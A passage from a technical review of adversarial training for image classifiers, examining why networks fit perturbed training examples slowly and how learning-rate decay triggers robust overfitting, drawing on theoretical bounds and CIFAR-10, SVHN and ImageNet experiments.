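A few theoretical results address training time, and they differ on whether an attack slows training. Wang, Zhang and Arora prove that gradient descent can bring the robust training loss of a two-layer network close to zero, even when some labels are wrong. For smooth activation functions, the number of iterations in their guarantee increases as the class centres move closer together but doesn't depend on the attack radius.

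This is because Wang, Zhang and Arora assume that the number of input dimensions exceeds a constant multiple of the square of the number of training examples. With that many dimensions, the examples lie so far apart compared with the attack radius that the attack reduces the margin only slightly. They have in mind settings such as medical data from a few patients. CIFAR-10 is at the other extreme, since it has 3,072 dimensions and the square of its training set size is 2.5 billion.

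Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, works out the exact course of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for linear-type models as the dimension grows. For adversarial least squares, the attack has nearly the same effect as two changes to ordinary training: a higher learning rate and a penalty that shrinks the weights. The effective learning rate is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\left(1 + \epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{2\,\mathcal{R}(w)}}\right)$$

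where $\mathcal{R}(w)$ is the clean risk, half the mean squared error. At ε = 0.5, with the ratio on the right equal to 1, the effective rate is 40% higher than the nominal one. Here the attack makes the updates larger. With squared loss, the gradient grows with the prediction error, and the attacker always increases that error.

Larger updates don't guarantee faster training, though. In ordinary least squares without noise, any constant learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version, because the largest safe step shrinks to zero at the optimum. The optimum also depends on the radius. When the inputs vary equally in every direction with variance 1, it is the same as the clean solution up to a radius of about 0.80, and beyond about 1.25 all the optimal weights are zero.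 The small MNIST networks reached a similarly useless solution.

Sabelli's results describe the path of training but don't give a fitting time to compare with clean training. Each update uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. The adversarial loss also can't reach zero unless zero weights already fit the data.

Li and Li's analysis comes closest to deriving why a neural network is slow to fit adversarial examples. They divide each artificial image into patches. One patch contains a signal of strength α, and the signal's sign gives the class. The other patches contain random noise that differs from image to image. The attacker can change only the signal patch, by up to almost α. With patches of 10,000 dimensions, the attack leaves less than about 1% of the signal.

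A two-layer convolutional network then learns in three phases under a mixture of clean and adversarial loss. The times below assume a cubic activation function, which Li and Li also used in their simulation:

1. The network learns the signal. After a time $T_0$ of order $1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the initial weights, it has learned enough to classify clean images.
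2. Progress on the signal nearly stops. The clean images no longer produce much gradient, and the perturbed ones contain very little signal. If 1% of the signal remains, the cubic activation cuts its contribution to a millionth.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image. This takes a time $T_1$ of order $N/(\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_p^3\,d^{3/2})$, where d is the number of dimensions in a patch and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

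Li and Li prove that with high probability, after enough iterations (polynomial in d), the clean test error and the robust training error are both close to zero, but the robust test error is approximately one half or higher, which is no better than random guessing between two classes.

They don't time a clean run, but the signal alone is enough to classify clean images, so clean training should take roughly $T_0$. Dividing the two times gives

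$$\frac{T_1}{T_0} \sim N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}\right)^3$$

The fraction in brackets compares the strength of the signal with the typical length of a noise patch, and Li and Li assume that the signal is stronger. Fitting the perturbed images therefore takes at least on the order of N times as long. The gradients from all the images move the weights towards the same signal, but the network fits the noise in each image using only that image's 1/N share of the average gradient.

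This result about training time supports the margin explanation. The attack removes almost all of the margin that the shared signal provides, so the network has to build a new one from details specific to individual images. In a simulation with 20 training images and 100 iterations, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images and 17.5% on new ones, while its clean test accuracy was 98.5%.

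The factor of N can't apply literally to CIFAR-10. A wide residual network fits the perturbed training set almost completely in 200 epochs, or about 78,000 updates. If clean training were N = 50,000 times faster, it would finish in about two updates. Real images share many features of different strengths, and an attack at 8/255 doesn't remove all of them. Li and Li's attacker also never changes the noise patches, so whatever the network memorises there stays usable for the rest of training. PGD can change any pixel, including those the network has just used to memorise an image, so the network may have to fit the same image again.

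## Training examples that change with the model

A second possible explanation for slow fitting is that the training examples change with the model. In PGD training, each weight update can change which perturbation is worst for an image, so the network may have to fit that image again. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* described adversarial training this way in 2014, as continually updating the supply of adversarial examples so that they stay effective against the current model.

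If this explanation is right, a network should fit adversarial examples much faster when nobody regenerates them.

### Fitting a fixed set

Fixed sets of perturbed images do seem quick to fit. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied data poisoning, the altering of a dataset so that networks trained on it fail on ordinary images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 25 perturbed copies of CIFAR-10, most at radius 8/255. On nearly 85% of the copies, the training loss reached 0.5 by epoch 10, while the learning rate was still at its starting value of 0.1.

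A loss of 0.5 is far from a complete fit, since it corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% on the correct label. Only nine of the 25 copies contained adversarial examples in the usual sense. The other 16 used synthetic patterns or perturbations that lower the loss, which should be easy to fit. But if 21 of the 25 copies reached the threshold by epoch 10, at least five of the nine adversarial sets were among them.

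This comparison is imperfect because a fixed set poses a different task. One of the nine sets came from a 250-step PGD attack on a separate, clean-trained network. A ResNet-18 trained on it peaked at 57.3% accuracy on clean test images, then fell to 8.15% by epoch 100. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, had already found that adversarial examples with their original labels can't train a classifier for natural images. The network apparently learns to predict the label from the perturbation. This works for the whole run if the perturbation is fixed, whereas in adversarial training the next attack would remove the pattern the network had learned. So fixed examples are easier to fit both because they stay the same and because their perturbations can help the network predict the label.

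Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples also gives little protection against new attacks. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), fresh attacks at radius 0.2 succeeded 32.2% of the time against a logistic regression classifier trained on clean data plus ten PGD copies of it generated from a frozen model. The rate was 1.6% when the PGD examples were regenerated during training. *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports an informal MNIST experiment in which a network began to overfit a precomputed adversarial set within two or three epochs, while one trained on clean data showed no overfitting in 20.

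*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) alternates between adversarial examples from the current model and examples from fixed, pretrained models, yet training converged more slowly than standard adversarial training. The paper attributes this to harder examples and a smaller batch size. Examples from a fixed source can therefore also be slow to fit if they are hard enough.

### A bound on how far the gradient can jump

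Dong and colleagues put the moving target into mathematical form. Take one training image x and two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Let L(θ) be the clean loss on the image and J(θ) the loss under its worst perturbation within radius ε. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\|_2 + 2\epsilon K$$

All gradients are with respect to the weights. The theorem assumes that there is a Lipschitz constant K such that moving the image by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Kr.

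The proof goes from one adversarial gradient to the other by way of the two clean ones:

1. At θ₁, the adversarial gradient is the ordinary gradient computed on the perturbed image. That image is at most ε away from x, so the gradient is within εK of the clean gradient at θ₁.
2. Going from the clean gradient at θ₁ to the clean gradient at θ₂ gives the first term on the right.
3. At θ₂, the adversarial gradient is again within εK of the clean one. The triangle inequality adds the three distances.

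As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the clean term goes to zero for a smooth network, but 2εK stays the same. This term is necessary because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one side of the allowed region to the other.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) had earlier proved a nearly identical bound under a slightly stronger assumption. They illustrate the jump with a one-weight model. The loss is log(1 + e^{θx}) and the clean input is x = 1, so training should make θ negative. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can choose any input from 0.4 to 1.6. When θ is just above zero, the worst input is 1.6 and the slope of the loss with respect to θ is 0.8. When θ is just below zero, the worst input is 0.4 and the slope is 0.2. At the clean input, the slope is 0.5 on both sides of zero. Near θ = 0, K is 0.5, so 2εK is 0.6, which equals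 the jump from 0.2 to 0.8.

Training still gets past zero in this case, but the gradient is smaller beyond it. At ε = 1.2, training gets stuck because the slope is 1.1 above zero and −0.1 below it, so gradient descent pushes θ back to zero from either side. With a constant small step size, θ repeatedly takes one large step to the left and about eleven small steps back. The gradient does not shrink toward zero, and θ stays near zero, where the model gives both classes equal probability. Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights also become optimal for multi-class linear classifiers at a large enough radius.

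### What the bound leaves open

The theorem's upper bound limits how much the gradient can jump, but it doesn't show that the gradient jumps at all. If the worst perturbation is the same at two nearby settings of the weights, the change in the gradient can be close to zero. The theorem also doesn't give a value for K in a real network. It covers one image at a time, so jumps on different images might partly cancel in a batch.

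The proof also requires only that the perturbation be no larger than ε, not that it be the worst one, so the same bound would hold if someone added fresh random noise of that size at every step. The theorem doesn't explain why one method of adversarial training should be less stable than another. Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES, but with a different constant, and they note that the two bounds aren't comparable.

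Liu and colleagues also study how the leftover term affects stochastic gradient descent. When the clean loss is smooth, the gradient eventually goes to zero in clean training, but under attack their proof guarantees only that the average gradient norm ends up no larger than about 4εK. Later papers include a similar term in bounds on test error. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) uses it to study robust overfitting, and *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that such a bound grows with the number of training steps even with unlimited data. These are also upper bounds, so finding out whether gradients are actually unstable requires measurement.

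### Measured changes in the gradient

Dong and colleagues moved a network's initial weights a short way in a random direction, regenerated the adversarial examples, and measured how far the gradient on each image had shifted. The PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly even after a very small move. The gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more smoothly.

They also compared the gradients on the same images between successive epochs. The cosine similarity was lower for PGD-AT, so the direction of the gradients changed more from one epoch to the next. Some of this instability may come from PGD's random starting point, which can lead two attacks on the same weights to different perturbations.

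Liu and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks equally far in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations found at the two ends. When the direction was random, the perturbations stayed very similar and robust error didn't change. Moving the weights along the direction in which the loss curves most made the perturbations much less similar and sharply increased robust error.

The two papers' apparently conflicting results on random directions aren't directly comparable, because one paper measured gradients at the start of training, the other measured perturbations at the end, and they scaled their random directions differently. Together, the results suggest that some weight updates change the perturbations more than others. In a trained network, a small update can leave most perturbations nearly unchanged unless it goes in one of the steep directions.

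### Random labels separate capacity from optimisation

Random labels are a severe test of fitting because the network has no shared pattern to learn and must memorise every image. Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with random labels at radius 8/255. It reached 99.55% robust training accuracy with TRADES, but training with PGD-AT failed to converge.

PGD-AT still failed to converge with larger networks (WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16), a single-step attack, other optimisers, a cosine learning rate schedule or a lower learning rate. It did converge at a perturbation radius of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above. PGD-AT and TRADES differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and with an ℓ2 attack.

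TRADES seems to succeed because the network memorises the clean images first. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy on clean training images rose while robust accuracy stayed flat, because the clean part of the loss had a much larger gradient than the robustness penalty. The penalty had more influence later. With PGD-AT, the network must instead fit perturbed images with arbitrary labels from the first update.

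Dong and colleagues then gave PGD-AT the same kind of start, with the loss

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{clean loss} + \gamma\cdot\text{adversarial loss}$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. Training now converged. By the end γ was 1, so the network was minimising exactly the loss that had defeated it before.

A high training error can mean that no setting of the weights fits the data (a lack of capacity) or that training doesn't find one that does (a failure of optimisation). The TRADES run had already shown that the model had enough capacity. The run with the gradual start shows that training can also reach a good fit under the PGD-AT loss, provided it doesn't begin with that loss. The original failure was therefore one of optimisation.

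It is less certain that unstable gradients caused the failure. Starting with the clean loss makes the early gradients more stable, but it also moves the network away from its initial state, where it gives nearly the same prediction for every image. If PGD-AT gets stuck near that state because the adversarial gradient there is too weak, as in the one-weight example, starting with the clean loss would also fix that.

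The random-label runs also qualify the earlier conclusion that ordinary regularisation hardly affects fitting. The table gives robust training accuracy with TRADES.

| Regularisation | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 99.53% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
| Data augmentation | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Dropout and weight decay | 99.20% | 81.38% |
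| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

The earlier conclusion fits the true labels better than the random ones. Accuracy on clean training images stayed above 99% in all twelve runs, so only the fit to perturbed images got worse. Like augmentation, dropout adds changes during training, by switching off a different random set of units each time. The effect of both would make sense if a changing target slows fitting, although this doesn't explain why weight decay is harmful only in combination.

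### The radius early and late in training

Liu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on training with true labels, the case that matters for the delay. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at several radii and recorded the gradient's size, the robust training error and the distance the weights had moved.

During the first 2,000 updates, a larger attack radius meant smaller gradients, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the robust training error fell more slowly. During the last 2,000, a larger radius meant larger gradients. Gradients were still sizeable in adversarial training, but almost zero by the end of clean training. Liu and colleagues interpret the sizeable late gradients as the weights bouncing around instead of settling. They also found that the loss curved more sharply around the final weights when the radius was larger, and that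 tuning the learning rate didn't make optimisation easier.

The slow start fits a plateau better than a moving target, since the gradients are small and not merely inconsistent. The large gradients at the end could be a result of incomplete fitting as much as a cause of it. A network that has fitted every image has almost no gradient left, but one that still misclassifies some perturbed images gets a gradient from them however stable the perturbations are.

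At very large radii, training on true labels can fail too. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, neither PGD-AT nor TRADES got close to 100% robust training accuracy at a radius of 32/255. At 64/255, PGD-AT didn't converge, and TRADES reached about 50%.

### Raising the radius gradually

If a large radius makes the start of training difficult, training can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues increased the radius from zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve. On CIFAR-10 it reached its full value of 8/255 halfway through the run and then stayed there.

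Warming up the radius helped most clearly on MNIST at radius 0.4, where it sped up training at low learning rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate worked less well. It gave worse results at the lowest rate tested, and training sometimes failed to converge at higher rates.

The narrowest MNIST networks failed to converge at a constant radius of 0.4, but with warm-up they did nearly as well as the wider ones. Warm-up might also have helped some of Li and Li's small MNIST networks, which gave constant predictions and appear to have too little capacity. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training favours units that always output zero, because no perturbation can change their output. In a narrow network, these units can fill a whole layer. The network's output then no longer depends on the image, and no gradient reaches the layers below.

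The gains on CIFAR-10 were small. Linear warm-up lowered a ResNet-18's final robust test error under PGD-10 from 55.0% to 53.5%, and it made almost no difference with a VGG network (56.2% and 56.1%). Liu and colleagues also restarted the schedules twice and combined the three resulting networks, which lowered the ResNet-18's error to 49.0% with a constant radius and 48.6% with linear warm-up. Most of that improvement evidently came from restarting the schedules and combining the networks.

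These are test errors, so they don't show whether warm-up shortened the time needed to fit the training set. The network with warm-up also trained at the full radius for only half the run, so the gain of 1.5 points may have come from having less time for robust overfitting.

Later results are mixed. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, reports no significant improvement from raising the radius linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) gives more support for a gradual increase, in image classifiers that start from ordinary pretrained weights and then train on adversarial examples for a new task. These networks take longer to start adapting to the task as the perturbations get stronger, and longer delays go with worse results, so the paper proposes raising the radius gradually. The delay suggests that pretraining alone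 doesn't make image classifiers fit adversarial examples as quickly as BERT did.

### How much of the delay on true labels this explains

The changing examples probably account for only part of the delay in the standard setting, with true labels and a radius of 8/255. TRADES had more stable gradients than PGD-AT early in training, but Dong and colleagues say the two behave similarly on true labels. If instability were the main obstacle, TRADES should fit those labels much sooner. Rice and colleagues' TRADES networks also hadn't converged after 100 epochs. For linear classifiers, the perceptron bound rises mainly because the margin is smaller, not because the perturbations change.

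Changing examples are less of a problem with true labels because many images share the same useful features. Their gradients therefore push much of each update in the same direction, even if the worst perturbation of any one image keeps changing. Random labels provide no such shared direction, which may be why PGD-AT fails on them even at 2/255 but works on true labels at 8/255.

A cleaner test would regenerate the perturbations against the current weights only every few epochs, vary that interval, and measure how long the model takes to fit the examples at each setting. The fixed-set experiments can't replace this test because their perturbations come from a different network and can be used to predict the label.

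The effect on true labels may well be greatest near the end of training. The images still misclassified by then include many atypical ones that the network can fit only by memorising them. Few other images support the weight updates that these images need, so they resemble images with random labels. Smaller weight updates change the worst perturbations less often, which should make these images easier to fit. This is one reason to expect fitting to improve suddenly when the learning rate drops.

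## How learning-rate decay starts rapid fitting

In the standard CIFAR-10 run, robust training accuracy rises, levels off while the learning rate is still 0.1, and climbs again once the rate drops to 0.01. The second climb seems surprising at first because each weight update is now about ten times smaller. If fitting only required moving the weights far enough, the drop should slow it down.

### Why large steps stop short

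A model with one weight shows how a large step size can prevent a good fit. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, so the best weight is zero. One step of gradient descent turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is below 2, w shrinks towards zero. If it is above 2, every step overshoots by more than the one before. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore can't settle in a valley whose curvature is above 2/η. With momentum κ, which carries part of the previous updates into each new one, the condition for settling becomes

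$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) applies this condition to adversarial training. With the paper's momentum of 0.9, the limit on curvature is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A real network's curvature differs by direction, and the sharpest direction has to meet the condition.

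Xu and Zhang trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual piecewise schedule and estimated the curvature of the loss at every epoch. Curvature in the sharpest directions stayed small until the first learning-rate decay, and rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150 while robust training error kept falling. They also argue mathematically that a very low adversarial loss requires high curvature in at least a few directions. If that is right, the weights that fit the perturbed training set lie in valleys too narrow for a learning rate of 0.1.

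Noise also raises the loss, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient and the weights jitter around the valley floor. Well below the curvature limit, the jitter in one direction adds roughly ηγ/(4(1 − κ)) to the average loss, where γ is the variance of the batch gradients in that direction. Cutting η tenfold cuts this extra loss tenfold, before the network has learned anything new. Xu and Zhang use this to explain why training and test accuracy both jump just after the decay. The longer climb in training accuracy that follows accompanies the rising curvature.

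This account explains how a model can fit more with smaller steps, but its derivation approximates the loss as quadratic near the current weights. Curvature and fit also rise together in the measurements, which doesn't prove that one makes the other possible.

### A balance between trainer and attacker

Wang and colleagues explain the plateau differently, as a game between a trainer (the optimiser) and an attacker (PGD). Their explanation relies on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a perturbation within the radius can reverse.

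At a learning rate of 0.1, the attack adds non-robust features from another class to each training image. The model can classify some of these images correctly from their robust features, but it can't memorise the rest, so accuracy stays level. After the learning rate decays, the model can fit its decision boundary to individual images. It then starts to memorise the non-robust features too, and the attack succeeds less and less often on the training set.

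The main evidence is a version of Wang and colleagues' thousand-epoch run with the learning rate held at 0.1. Robust accuracy levelled off on training and test images, and robust overfitting never appeared. In the run with decays, robust training accuracy kept climbing while robust test accuracy fell.

When different runs decayed the learning rate at different epochs, each began to overfit soon after its own decay. Rice and colleagues had earlier moved the first decay to epochs 60, 70, 80 and 90, and robust overfitting occurred in every case. Varying the decay epoch gives stronger evidence that decay starts the overfitting than a single curve that bends at epoch 100. If overfitting began after a fixed amount of training, moving the decay wouldn't move the onset.

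To test for memorisation more directly, Wang and colleagues attacked the training images at epoch 60, using the stronger attack mentioned earlier (radius 16/255), and stored the perturbed images that the network misclassified. They then tested later versions of the network, from epoch 150 onwards, on these images. The network classified most of them correctly when trained with learning-rate decay, but fewer than 25% without it.

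The result without decay is also relevant to the moving-target explanation of slow fitting. More than three quarters of the stored images still fooled the network at least 90 epochs later. If the worst perturbations changed completely as the weights changed, most of the old ones should have stopped fooling it. The network therefore seems to keep failing on much the same perturbations at a constant learning rate of 0.1, although the large radius makes the stored images unusually hard.

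A separate experiment tested whether the perturbations contain features of the wrong class. Wang and colleagues took perturbed training images that the network had misclassified and relabelled them with its wrong answers, so a dog mistaken for a cat was labelled "cat". They then used ordinary training on these images alone. The network reached over 55% accuracy on clean test images with their true labels, but with random training labels accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance. The perturbed dog images must therefore contain features that help a network recognise real cats.

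### How a falsely learned feature helps the attacker

Memorising the training set usually does little harm in clean training. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the harm under attack works like this, with dogs and cats as the two classes:

1. Before the decay, the attacker adds a non-robust cat feature to a training image of a dog, and the network classifies the image as a cat.
2. After the decay, the network memorises the perturbed image with its correct label, dog. In doing so it learns to treat that cat feature as evidence for "dog".
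3. Now take a test image of a cat. Before the decay, the attacker had to add features of another class to make the network misclassify it. After the decay, it can add the cat feature instead, and the network classifies the cat as a dog.

An attacker who starts from a picture of a cat should find cat features more easily than features of other classes, so the false association makes the attack easier.

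If this explanation is right, a network that often mistook training dogs for cats before the decay should more often mistake test cats for dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested this on all 90 ordered pairs of the ten classes. For each pair, they compared the rate of one error on the training set before the decay with the change in the reverse error on the test set. The correlation grew steadily after the decay and stayed close to zero when the learning rate was not decayed.

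The run without decay is a weak control because its test errors hardly change, so the training errors have little to correlate with. Dogs and cats also look alike, so errors between them might increase in both directions regardless of the mechanism.

A change in the test errors is harder to explain by similarity alone. Before the decay, the network mistook some classes for others much more often than the reverse. Wang and colleagues measured this asymmetry by putting the errors in a matrix A, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and calculating the size (spectral norm) of A − Aᵀ, which is zero when errors are equally common in both directions. It was at least 350 before epoch 100 and had fallen to 150 or less by about epoch 200. Errors in the rarer direction had become relatively more common, as the shortcut account predicts.

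Two further tests support the account less directly:

- After the decay, they attacked test images and showed the successful ones to the network from epoch 60. That earlier network agreed with the wrong answers less and less often as overfitting got worse, so the attacks seemed to contain fewer features of the class they led to. Some of this could simply be the two networks drifting apart.
- They added weak non-robust features to the training images, with perturbations of at most 4/255 that lowered the loss, and trained for ten more epochs from epoch 100. Stronger features led to worse robustness on test images, and the damage was much greater with a decay than without one. But these features pointed to the correct class, so the test shows that relying on non-robust features is harmful, not that the network learns them backwards.

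### Larger decays and stronger attacks

If a smaller learning rate gives the trainer more power to memorise, a larger drop should produce more overfitting. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no decay) to 20. Robust overfitting increased with each increase in the factor.

A larger drop in the learning rate can also lower the best robust test error, a benefit that gets little emphasis in the balance account. Rice and colleagues tested different post-decay rates on the same kind of network. The best robust test error was 49.3% when the rate fell from 0.1 to only 0.05, and 46.0% when it fell to 0.006. Robust overfitting followed in both runs. The decay evidently lets the network learn something useful before the harmful memorisation outweighs it, or at least reduces the noise enough to reveal what the network has already learned.

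In Wang and colleagues' runs with attack radii from zero to 20/255, robust overfitting increased with the radius up to about 10/255 and then decreased.

The claim that robust overfitting worsens as the attack radius increases from small values is well supported. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that in CIFAR-10 training runs at radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, overfitting was mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the mild overfitting is that a weak attack adds few non-robust features, so memorising them does little damage.

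At larger radii, where robust overfitting declines, they argue that the attack is strong enough to prevent memorisation even after the learning rate decays. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks fit their training data less completely as the radius grows. However, a network trained at 20/255 might never show robust overfitting, or it might just need more epochs. Either way, the standard radius of 8/255 is close to the worst case, because it is large enough for memorisation to do harm but small enough for the network to memorise its training data.

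### SVHN and ImageNet as independent checks

Rice and colleagues published their experiments three years before the balance account, so the timing of overfitting on their other datasets is a useful test of it. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they used a starting rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and again scheduled the first decay for epoch 100. Robust overfitting began long before that decay, and with an ℓ2 attack, robust test error started to rise after epoch 9. In that run, the error rose only from 25.2% at its best to 26.4% at the end, but with an ℓ∞ attack it rose from 39.0% to 45.6%.

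Robust overfitting can begin without a learning-rate decay. Rice and colleagues suggest that it begins when the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below that threshold.

Their runs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fit this idea. They continued training two publicly released robust networks. The network trained against ℓ2 attacks had already had 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01. More training at 0.01 changed little. After the rate fell to 0.001, robust test error rose from a best of 63.0% to an average of 94.8% over the last five epochs.

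The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks already had a learning rate of 0.001 when the researchers took it over. Its robust test error fell slightly, from 66.4% to 62.7% at the best checkpoint, then rose to 85.5% by the end of training without any further learning-rate decay. These figures are noisy (the final error has a standard deviation of almost nine points), and nobody knows the network's full training history, but the direction of change is clear enough.

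| Network | Rate with no lasting rise in robust test error | Rate at which the rise occurred |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.1, for 1,000 epochs | 0.05 and below |
| PreActResNet-18, SVHN, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | – | 0.01, from the start |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | – | 0.001 |

If there is a learning-rate threshold, it clearly varies between settings. A rate of 0.01 was low enough for overfitting on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but apparently not for the ℓ2 network on ImageNet. This is consistent with the curvature explanation, because the sharpness of the loss valleys that fit the training set should depend on the dataset, the network and the attack.

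### What the borrowed theory supports

For the claim that a lower rate favours non-robust features, Wang and colleagues rely on Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*. That paper is about clean training and has no attacker. It analyses a two-layer network on artificial data containing two kinds of pattern:

- Noisy patterns, which a simple linear classifier can fit, but which take many examples to learn well.
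- Low-noise patterns, which need a non-linear classifier, but which a network can learn from few examples.

Some examples contain only low-noise patterns or only noisy ones, and many contain both. With a large learning rate, noise in the updates keeps changing which units respond to an input. Learning the low-noise patterns requires a very particular arrangement of active units, so the network can't learn them until the rate drops. Before the drop, it learns the noisy patterns from every example that has them. A network that starts at a small rate learns the low-noise patterns right away. It then learns little about the noisy patterns from examples that contain both, and does worse on new data that has only noisy patterns.

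Li, Wei and Ma found the same order of learning on real photographs. They added an easily memorised patch of 7 by 7 pixels to CIFAR-10 images. About 64% of the training images contained both photograph and patch, 16% only the patch and 20% only the photograph. A network with a small learning rate learned the patch very quickly, while one with a large rate did not learn it until the rate decayed at epoch 30. The network with the small rate reached only 70% accuracy on unmodified photographs, compared with about 83% when the same method was used to train on ordinary CIFAR-10.

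This supports the timing in the balance account, since a large learning rate can keep a network from fitting certain patterns until the rate decays. It is also consistent with the SVHN runs, where a low starting rate allowed memorisation from the beginning.

But Li, Wei and Ma's theory doesn't explain the harm. The patterns their network learns after the decay generalise easily to new data, and learning them raises test accuracy. Wang and colleagues equate these patterns with non-robust features, yet in their experiment with stored images, memorising the features didn't improve robustness on test images. In Li, Wei and Ma's theory, the network that suffers is also the one that never had a large learning rate, whereas in robust overfitting a network suffers even after 100 epochs at 0.1. The case for harm therefore depends on the class-pair argument and its tests.

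### Does decay cause the overfitting?

For the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, learning-rate decay seems to do more than bring forward memorisation that would have happened anyway. At a constant rate of 0.1, the network showed no sign of robust overfitting in 1,000 epochs, while runs with a decay overfitted soon after it. If the decay only changed the timing, overfitting at the constant rate would have to be delayed by more than 900 epochs, and the level training curve gives no evidence of such a delay.

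Other networks, however, overfit even at a constant learning rate. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) used PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate and residual networks of several widths. Robust test error fell throughout training for the smallest network and fell then rose for a medium-sized one. For a WRN-28-5, it fell, rose, and fell again after 1,000 epochs. The learning rate that allows overfitting therefore probably depends on the size of the network.

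A low rate isn't sufficient either. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) describes an accidental test, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. An earlier method seemed to show no robust overfitting on this dataset. Its paper described decays at epochs 60 and 70, but its code divided the rate by ten at every epoch after the 60th. Within five epochs the rate was about a millionth, and the weights had practically stopped moving. With the schedule that the paper described, robust accuracy on test images declined steadily after the first decay. The rate has to be low enough for the network to memorise, and high enough for it to get there. (Wang and colleagues' largest factor, 20, left the rate at 0.005, so their rising curve wouldn't have shown this.)

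Overfitting to adversarial examples may not require an attacker who responds as the network trains. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran ordinary training on the fixed set. The new network clearly overfitted at a radius of 16/255, but not when Gaussian noise replaced the attack, even at 80/255. They attribute the overfitting to label noise. A dog image that the attack has made somewhat catlike keeps the label "dog", which is now partly wrong, and a network that memorises the label learns the error. This is close to the false association between cat features and dogs, but it doesn't require a game between the network and an attacker.

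Learning-rate decay is therefore best understood as removing an obstacle to memorising perturbed images. This memorisation harms robustness, and it can also happen at a constant learning rate if that rate is low enough for the network and the data. Smoother schedules remove the obstacle more gradually. *Soften to Defend* (2024) found that robust overfitting still occurs with a cosine schedule, and that only the length of the level stage changes.

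If memorisation causes robust overfitting, robust training error should predict when overfitting begins better than the epoch or learning rate. Two runs with different schedules should then start to overfit at a similar robust training error, even if they reach it a hundred epochs apart.

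## How far fitting has gone when robust overfitting begins

When robust test error starts to rise, an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 still misclassifies at least a sixth of its training images under attack. Robust test error continues to rise as the network fits those images.

### The CIFAR-10 learning curve

In the first run shown in Rice and colleagues' paper, a WRN-28-10's robust test error rose from a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate decay to 51.4% at the end of training. The number of test images it classified correctly under attack therefore fell by about one seventh.

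Most of the overfitting happens soon after the first learning rate decay, so Rice and colleagues left out the last 50 epochs when they tuned the schedule for a PreActResNet-18.

They plot robust training error but don't give figures for it. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, give counts that bound it. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 ten times each, took each run at its peak robust accuracy, and counted the training images that all ten runs got wrong and those that all ten got right. A run's robust training error can't be lower than the share of images that every run got wrong, or higher than the share that at least one run got wrong. The table gives the counts for PGD-AT.

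| Network | Wrong in all ten runs | Right in all ten runs | Robust training error at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 13,898 | 22,518 | 28% to 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 25,927 | 17% to 48% |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,816 | 24,003 | 6% to 52% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2,608 | 21,277 | 5% to 57% |

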